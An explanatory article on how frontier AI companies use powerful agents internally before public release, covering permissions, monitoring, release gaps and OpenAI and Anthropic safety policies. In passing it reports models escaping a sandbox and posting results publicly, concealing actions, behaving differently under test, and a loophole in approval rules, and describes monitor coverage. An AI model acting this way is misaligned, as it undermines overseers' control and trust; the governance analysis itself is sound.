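# Internal use of high-permission AI agents by their developers before public release

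## Internal deployment and the checks before public release

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use those models themselves before selling them. Staff often spend weeks or months using a new model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, and a few models never leave the company. AI governance researchers call this practice internal deployment and the companies frontier developers. Internal deployment became a distinct topic around 2025. By then, models could carry out long tasks with little supervision, but most outside scrutiny still began on the day of public release.

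### What counts as internal deployment

The usual definition of internal deployment comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". External deployment means making the system available to customers or the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from development, when people are still building the tool. Once deployed internally, the tool is doing useful work, though only for the company that made it.

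Internal testing is harder to classify because it overlaps with deployment. Staff test a model to learn about it and deploy it to get work done, but they also learn what it can do by using it at work and seeing what breaks. A test can have effects outside the company as easily as real work can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a model got around its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and posted its results to a public code repository.

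The contested word in Apollo's definition is "exclusively". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately omit it because a model can do privileged tasks inside the developer while also being on public sale. They count any model that does such tasks, meaning those that materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) include unreleased models, but include released ones only if they run inside the company with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

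Under Apollo's definition, a model stops being internally deployed once it is released, even if the copy working on the company's training code keeps exactly the same permissions. That definition suits the question of what a model may do before it has passed the release checks. Charnock and colleagues' definition is better for judging how exposed a company is on any given day.

### Agents, permissions and misalignment

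An AI agent is a model set up to carry out multi-step tasks with tools, under limited human direction. Given a coding task, an agent reads the files, edits them, runs the program, looks at the error and tries again, perhaps for hours, whereas a chatbot stops after returning an answer.

How much an agent can affect depends on its permissions, the technical rights to read, change or run something. Stix and colleagues sort these loosely into access (reading the company's code, using its computing clusters), writing (producing new code, including the code that trains future models) and execution (putting that code into effect). In 2025 they found no public evidence of the permissions that internal systems had, so they mostly reasoned from what would be useful to a developer.

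Internal autonomy, which is distinct from permissions, is the range of actions an agent may take within its developer's organization without a person approving each one. An agent that can launch a training run but has to ask every time has high permissions and low autonomy. Stix and colleagues describe increasing levels of use, from light help with someone's work, to taking over part of a job, to a "virtual coworker" that handles a whole project. Approving every step becomes less realistic at higher levels, because agents may produce code faster than engineers can read it.

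Internal models can also differ from the ones customers get. Developers commonly keep a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Researchers want it because refusals interfere with measuring what the underlying model can do.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. Stix and colleagues describe two main causes. Developers may mistakenly reward the wrong thing, so the model learns unwanted behaviour, or a model that behaves well in training may act differently in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Scheming, a narrower and more worrying idea, is the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. A scheming model would, for example, deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid restrictions. Both matter more in AI research automation, where developers use AI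 systems to design, train and test other AI systems, because a fault in one model can then pass to the next.

Developers set out their approach to such risks in frontier safety policies, which are published commitments specifying which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Developers normally also publish a system card with each major model, describing its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety case goes further, giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Delaney and colleagues ask for something close to a safety case whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use.

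### One model, from training to announcement

The early development of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, is unusually well documented. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first trained it on public, private and machine-generated data, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. Staff saved snapshots during training, including a helpful-only one.

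With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff use a snapshot as soon as the evaluations it ran during training looked good enough, including in coding agents that could act with some freedom. The early signs from Mythos Preview were strong enough that the company first kept the model out of agentic tools for 24 hours and restricted it to a small testing group. During that time, a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, mainly to find out whether the model might damage the company's own systems. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block, and the first early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

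Training continued while staff used successive versions widely and some outside pilot users got access. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response to what people saw. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks. On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work.

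The release gate, meaning the tests, reviews and approvals a model must pass before external deployment, normally comes at the end of this sequence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) equates deployment decisions with decisions to release a model, application or service, but acknowledges that the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

Anthropic's staff had worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks by the time it reached its pre-release checks. Anthropic reports a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all with earlier versions, and acknowledges that it did not know how risky those versions were when it first deployed them. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the tasks people gave it by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. In the terms above, this is misalignment without a settled scheme, although in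 rare cases the model did try to conceal its actions.

Anthropic looked at what the model could do to other people's software and declined to sell it, so the check before public release arguably worked. But that decision only restricted outsiders' access and put no limit on what the model may do inside the company. By Anthropic's account, the decision also did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

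### How long the gap lasts

Few comparable intervals are known, because companies seldom publish the date when staff first got access to a model. In the table below, the figures for GPT-4 and Voice Engine come from Stix and colleagues, and the later ones are based on dates that Anthropic and OpenAI published.

| Model | Inside the company | Outside the company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Available to staff before release | March 2023 | About six months |
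| Voice Engine, a speech generator (OpenAI) | Finished in late 2022 | Early 2024 | Over a year |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected partners only | Six weeks to the announcement |
| Unnamed long-running model (OpenAI) | By about May 2026 | No release announced by 20 July 2026 | Two months or more |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Under evaluation by 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |

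These numbers do not all measure the same thing. The GPT-4 figure covers both internal use and safety testing. The Astra figure counts from a public notice, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in which the company said that recent evaluations had left it unable to rule out critical hacking ability. The model clearly existed before the notice, so OpenAI had it for at least 27 days before release. But staff may not have been using Astra as an agent while it was being evaluated, so the figure gives little indication of how long they used it that way.

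The public record is too thin to show whether the gap before public release has been shrinking. Delaney and colleagues think it has, and contrast GPT-4's six months with three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5. The comparison is weak because, according to their own footnote, the three weeks are the time that METR, an outside evaluation group, had access to the model, and OpenAI may have had it for much longer. Mythos Preview's six weeks would fit a shortening trend if the model had then gone on general sale, but it did not. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney still describe a gap of months as the rule for the most powerful systems.

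When a developer delays only a model's public release, its staff and the agents they run have more time with a model that the company does not yet consider ready for customers. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections. It avoided some of this extra internal use by also pausing internal work that fell short of its new safeguards.

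Some systems have no planned public release. Meta built TestGen-LLM, which writes software tests, solely for its own work on Instagram and Facebook. Safe Superintelligence has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so Stix and colleagues inferred that the company will very likely keep everything it builds before then internal. They expected other companies to have commercial reasons to do the same, because a model that can do an AI researcher's job may be worth more to its owner than the fees customers would pay for it, and selling it helps competitors catch up.

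In 2026, danger was more often the reason developers held a model back, though not always permanently. By June, Anthropic was releasing a newer model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of its powerful capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). But in November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report citing more than two dozen sources, described a widening gap between what the newest systems can do and what people can control. According to the summary in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, insiders had begun to debate whether future frontier models should be for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays the further claim that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones.

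Those accounts are mostly anonymous and describe systems that outsiders cannot examine, and employees who talk to reporters are unlikely to be a representative sample. An on-the-record remark from Anthropic's spokesperson deserves more weight. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes the spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

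### The claim, in parts that can be tested

The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. Versions differ on how plausible the harm must be and how great a burden the protection may impose.

Applied to internal deployment, it gives a claim with three parts:

1. AI agents inside frontier developers hold high permissions.
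2. No release gate covers them while they are internal.
3. Precaution should therefore attach earlier, at the point where the developer grants an agent its autonomy.

Whether an agent has high permissions is a factual question once there is a standard for judging them. The relevant facts are whether the agent can change training code, access the stored model, start large computing jobs or reach the internet, and which of these it can do without asking. If most internal agents worked in sealed environments with read-only access, the argument would fail.

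Taken literally, the statement about release gates is true by definition, since a check on release does not govern what happens before it. A more useful question is whether any check of similar weight applies between training and internal use, and who can enforce it. By September 2026, the answer was no longer simply no. Anthropic had its 24-hour review and planned to repeat it for future models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before more staff could use the model as a coding agent. Both companies designed these checks and judged the results themselves. Kwon and Casper find that legal duties are triggered mainly by external release, though California and New York both explicitly address internal use.

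Most of the disagreement is about whether high permissions and a missing check before internal use justify precaution when an agent is granted autonomy. Those two conditions would show that a company is exposed, but not that serious harm is plausible enough to act on or that an earlier check would catch it. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview before internal use, but the tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which were found only when staff used the model under monitoring. This complicates the case for simply moving testing earlier. OpenAI had much the same experience with its long-running model and concluded that testing beforehand has to be combined with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause. On that view, precaution when granting autonomy would mean starting an agent with few permissions and widening them slowly, whatever its test results.

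## What AI agents can reach and do inside their developer

A developer that wants to start agents with few permissions must know which permissions matter and which ones its agents already have. In 2025, outsiders, including Stix and colleagues, could mostly only guess. Since then, Anthropic in particular has published a lot about how its agents work, and several of those guesses match ordinary practice there.

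### Permissions and levels of use

An agent's access can extend beyond ordinary code to unpublished training methods and the workings of the company's safety and security systems. Stix and colleagues give the example of a model that has to read a company's code in order to review it. If the monitoring software is in the same codebase, the model can read how the company monitors it.

Write permissions let an agent create new material, usually code, for people or other systems to use. Execute permissions let it add that code to the shared repository, update a dataset, start a job on a computing cluster or call another agent. Stix and colleagues also include acting through robots, or through people who carry out a model's instructions, under execute permissions.

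These categories overlap in practice. Many software companies automatically run tests on any new code, so an agent that only has permission to write files can sometimes get them run as well.

The most sensitive permissions concern the AI system itself. Stix and colleagues warn that, without limits set in advance, an agent could hold permissions over its own weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model), its own training and the mechanisms for overseeing it, or over those of its successor.

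The three levels of use differ in who makes the decisions. In light use, a person does the task with some help from the AI. In work support, a human or another AI system decides what to do with the result. A virtual worker makes its own decisions as it works, and in the most extreme case it replaces whole teams.

Permissions tend to grow with the level of use, because an agent that works overnight can't rely on someone to paste in each file. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a similar progression at the company. From 2023 to 2025, staff copied snippets of code out of a chatbot. Coding agents then began to edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents ran code themselves and passed hours of work to other agents.

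### How internal versions differ from released ones

Customers use a model through an interface that the developer meters and logs, subject to content filters and usage rules. Employees may be able to change the model's configuration. Kwon and Casper's examples are the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any request, and the model's connections to other tools.

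Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who can write any system prompt could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest. They cite a public example of how much one line can change a model's behavior. In 2025 journalists reported that the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had at one point included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemed to confirm it. Far fewer people see an internal model's answers than saw those of Grok 3, which was a public product.

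Some companies appear to let staff train their own variants of a model. Stix and colleagues worry that these variants are hard to track, and that other staff may reuse one without checking what went into it.

An agent may also decide which other agents to start and what to tell them. Stix and colleagues allow for an internal model whose only users are AI systems. Kwon and Casper argue that such a group of agents can behave in ways that no member would alone. If they are right, a company can't establish that the group is safe by testing each model separately, or by checking only the group's inputs and outputs.

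Much of this was inference when Stix and colleagues wrote. The table compares their position with later accounts.

| Difference from the released version | Stix and colleagues, 2025 | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only models | Normal in research; use in everyday internal tools a possibility | Anthropic saved a helpful-only snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview |
| System prompts that staff can edit | Company practice unclear | Kwon and Casper say this happens in some cases, but name no company |
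| Running code and working on clusters | Inferred | Anthropic describes both |
| Agents directing other agents | Inferred | Anthropic says its agents delegate hours of work |
| Merging code with no human approval | Expected, as code volume outgrows human review | Anthropic has automated review, but human review is still a bottleneck |
| Rights over the agent's own weights or oversight | Raised as a possibility | Anthropic's essay describes no such rights |

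The best-supported entries come from one company, which chose what to describe. They show that at least one frontier developer gives its agents wide permissions, but not that all developers do. The last row matters most for the worst scenarios, and it still rests on conjecture.

### One research task, step by step

Suppose a researcher's training runs keep becoming unstable near the end, and she asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. Both steps are ordinary in software work.

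1. The agent receives the task. It needs no permission yet except to be running. The human check is the researcher's choice of goal, and of what the agent may touch while pursuing it. The next model inherits nothing directly, though her definition of "fixed" will decide which changes survive.

2. It reads the training code and the logs of earlier runs. This uses access permission. Someone decided beforehand which repositories the agent may open, and after that probably nobody watches each file it reads. Reading changes nothing in the next model. The agent does now know how the company trains its models, and perhaps how it tests them.

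3. It edits the code, using write permission. Programmers normally work on a separate copy, called a branch, so the shared version stays as it was. The researcher could read the edit at this point, but she has little reason to until she knows whether it works. The next model inherits nothing so long as the edit stays on the branch.

4. It launches an experiment, which takes execute permission and a share of a computing cluster. A company can require a person's approval for jobs above a certain size, or cap what the agent may spend. The next model inherits the conclusion that people draw from the result. If the agent ran ten variants and reported the best one, the researcher may adopt a setting that did well by luck.

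5. It proposes a merge, meaning that it asks to add its edit to the shared code. Proposing takes write permission and completing the merge takes execute permission. Here a human reviewer can read the change and refuse it. If the merge goes through, every later model trained with that code inherits the change, along with any fault in it.

Code review, the most familiar check, comes at the last step, when someone proposes a merge. By then the agent has already used the cluster and, if the experiment could reach the internet, could have affected other people too. Code review protects the codebase but can't prevent these earlier actions.

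Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. Claude changed one setting at a time on the running jobs until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would have needed two to three days. Claude was this fast largely because it could act on live systems without a person approving each test.

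Before a change merges at Anthropic, an automated Claude tool reviews it for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective check, the company estimated that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public service. The tool is a useful addition to human review, since those bugs had got past skilled engineers, but it would be a poor replacement because it would have missed the other two thirds. It may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the code if both are from the same family.

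### How capable the agents are

The evidence for what agents can do with their permissions is strongest where a person has fixed the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't translate into faster training of real models.

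In a second experiment, Anthropic gave agents more freedom to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, shared findings with each other, and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

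Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Current agents seem more useful for getting a stuck project moving than for taking over a project from a good researcher.

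The agents also still fail fairly often. By May 2026, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points from six months before. Claude again judged which sessions succeeded.

### How much of the work they do

The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes, which varies widely with the definition. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 is over 80%, counting lines merged into its production codebase that it can attribute to Claude. Before February 2025, that share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders have also said 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said AI wrote 100% of his code, while a spokesperson gave 70% to 90% for the whole company.

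Other companies have reported lower shares of AI-written code, though mostly at earlier dates. AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024, according to Stix and colleagues. Fortune reports that Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025. Fortune also cites a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

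None of these percentages measures autonomy. Code can be 100% AI-written whether an engineer dictates every function to a model or lets an agent work unsupervised overnight.

The amount of code merged doesn't measure research speed. Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A simple model from the discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa shows why it might. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and that all research needs both in fixed proportion. If code took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as much research. That would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the proportions are not fixed or that much of the new code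 does less for research than the old code did. Kwa works at METR, an outside evaluation group, but was giving his own opinion, and he notes that others there disagree.

The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026, is a better guide to autonomy. Its scale, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no area that the company measured had reached AL5.

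About a quarter of the work had reached something like what Stix and colleagues call the virtual worker, but with a supervisor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that introduced the index, acknowledges that the company used its own models to make the ratings. As a rough baseline, Anthropic found in an earlier staff survey that employees used Claude in 60% of their work, but that most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. The two measures are too different to calculate a trend, but both describe a workplace where people mostly supervise AI closely.

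The September post also reported that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000. This counts only agents running at once on one platform, so the number that start and finish in a day could be much higher.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026. That month, the company said in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed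 successfully.

These figures all come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have so far tested only part of what they report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also found that Anthropic's survey of staff about their use of models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The same doubt applies to a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, in which the median respondent claimed to produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic itself expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

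For its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed Anthropic employees and analysed internal data that the company provided from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to a summary by Globaia, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The gain may be confined to tasks that a computer can grade, and messier work may have sped up less.

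METR's work is the best outside evidence so far that internal AI use has large effects, but few people can check it because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR was studying how fast Anthropic's capabilities are growing and how much of that is due to AI, so its work doesn't test the company's count of agents or what those agents have permission to do.

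### Why people cannot approve every action

The simplest way to limit internal autonomy is to have a person approve each consequential action, such as starting a job or changing shared code. If 30,000 agents each took 50 such actions a day, there would be 1.5 million actions to review daily. A reviewer who handled 200 in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and the company would need 7,500 reviewers, plus more to cover weekends. The number of agents comes from Anthropic, and the other inputs are assumptions. With half as many actions per agent, the company would still need 3,750 full-time reviewers.

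Anthropic's actual volume is larger because the company counts smaller steps. Raj reports that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August, or about 32 million a day. If each reviewer checked 200 decisions a day, reviewing them all would take about 160,000 people. Most of those decisions are presumably trivial and would not need individual human review.

Raj describes an automated monitor that checks every agent action on the company's platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and a second system that examines the agents' activity afterwards. The first monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. The monitoring also flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a human.

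People see about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the software selects for closer review. Whether that is enough depends on what the software misses, which the blocking rate doesn't measure. A blocking rate of one in 47,000 is equally consistent with agents that almost never try anything harmful and with a monitor that fails to recognise most of what they try. To find out which is true, someone would have to plant known bad actions and count how many get through, or have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the software didn't flag.

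A company has many options between approving every action and reading 50 cases a week. If only one in a hundred of the 1.5 million illustrative actions needed approval, the company would need 75 reviewers, which a large developer could afford. Several of the 2025 proposals to limit permissions rely on sorting actions in this way. It is hard to choose which actions should need approval. For example, a rule about large computing jobs does not catch an agent that splits its work into many small ones, which it might do just because small jobs start sooner.

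## What developers' own policies require before internal use

OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has covered "significant agents deployed only internally" since April 2025, more than a year before the events of 2026 made the subject prominent. OpenAI's internal agents are therefore not entirely ungated, but most of the framework concerns release, and its rules for internal use leave the company a lot of discretion.

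### What OpenAI's 2025 wording requires

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three capabilities that could cause such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of risk. OpenAI's other safety rules would cover an agent that breaks into one company's servers, since the damage would normally be far too small to count as severe harm.

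OpenAI's framework covers an internal agent only if it is a substantial advance on existing systems and has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no earlier safeguards report addresses. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

OpenAI must test a covered agent before deploying it. Staff run automated evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses and send the results to the advisory group. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper tests. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could occur, the existing safeguards and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

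So testing does come before deployment, at least on paper. The rules on safeguards are looser. In general, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, but the guidelines for each capability treat internal use differently:

- **Biological and chemical:** OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment.
- **Cybersecurity:** it requires the same for external deployment, plus safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment".
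- **AI self-improvement:** it requires only security controls, which mainly protect models and company systems from attackers and untrustworthy insiders.

OpenAI sets the High threshold for self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every one of its researchers a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. This describes a strong internal coding agent better than the thresholds in the other two categories do, so it is odd that the guideline for it contains no safeguard against the agent itself. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model as a potential response to growing autonomy.

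If OpenAI gave 30 engineers an agent with High hacking ability, its framework would require evaluations first. The framework's general rule would also require safeguards against misalignment, because it applies to any deployment, but its cybersecurity guideline would require them only if the deployment were large-scale. OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale", so it isn't clear whether the company should count the engineers or the copies of the agent they run, which could number in the thousands.

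OpenAI's policy in 2025 already included limits on an agent's permissions and autonomy among the possible safeguards against misalignment, such as restricting its internet access, credentials and computing resources, and using a system that enforces human approval of its actions. OpenAI could instead leave the agent's permissions broad and argue that the model reliably follows instructions. That argument looks weaker now that both OpenAI and Anthropic have found serious misbehaviour in internal use that their earlier tests had missed.

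Critics noticed early that the framework was loose. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment as a big improvement on the previous version, but complained that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim in its title, which parts of the framework support. OpenAI's leadership can accept any remaining risk, and can decide without the advisory group, whose members it appoints. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse a decision but doesn't have to examine each one.

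Practice also varied between companies. In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether external safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One company said all external tests for scheming, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and hacking had come before broad internal deployment, while another said its external tests had finished afterwards.

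OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy frontier AI laws. It applies to models that the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use, and it documents why. The framework at least treats internal use as needing approval. However, OpenAI describes its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those related to self-improvement, and loss of control is the category that matters most for an agent used inside the company.

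### OpenAI's changes from August to November 2026

The 2025 framework was much firmer about Critical models, committing OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI was only then rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

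OpenAI halted only some of its training. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned training run while continuing with smaller ones. One could defend this partial halt by arguing that preliminary evidence isn't a finding. But the framework also calls for extra safeguards during the development of any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, so the company's strictest rules already applied.

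The August changes applied more directly to work inside the company than the 2025 rules had. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems. The company also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and expanded its monitoring. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The company had already paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new safeguards.

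On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an even earlier check, which would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

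OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a more definite process. It divides a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxed environments, internal deployment for practical work, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. The test for internal use is now whether employees are about to use the model for real work, which is simpler than the 2025 test of whether an agent is significant enough to count.

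During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it can't yet be sure of a model's alignment, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Models in internal deployment may get access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system controls and real-time monitoring, which now covers every internal deployment that uses tools. The review before internal deployment therefore comes just before the model's permissions widen, which is where a precautionary rule would put it.

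The quality of that review depends on the tests behind it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents get around explicit refusals, attack systems outside their task, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. A model may recognise a test and behave differently. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was checking obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. This supports using the tests to compare models, but it doesn't show that a model with a good score is safe to give wide permissions.

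OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model after approval. IT之家 describes a "Control Room" system that can stop further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The system is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each need to build their own off switch. It would matter a great deal for an agent that works for days, though it does little about an action that takes two seconds.

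OpenAI writes that its determinations under the November process "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. An outsider can't tell from this which internal deployments go to either body and which the research teams approve themselves.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports and the dropped pledge

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keep the risks of its own models acceptable whatever competitors did, which meant pausing if it could not make them safe in time. In one version, the company promised that if it couldn't put certain safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

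The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It has promised to follow those recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. A clarification in April added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

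One of the policy's thresholds fits internal agents especially well because it covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and deception. Anthropic expects the most likely near-term case to be AI used extensively inside major AI companies, where a system could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Unlike OpenAI's 2025 thresholds, which measure a model's capabilities, this one also depends on how the company uses the model and what access it grants, so a model could meet the threshold after being given more access, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

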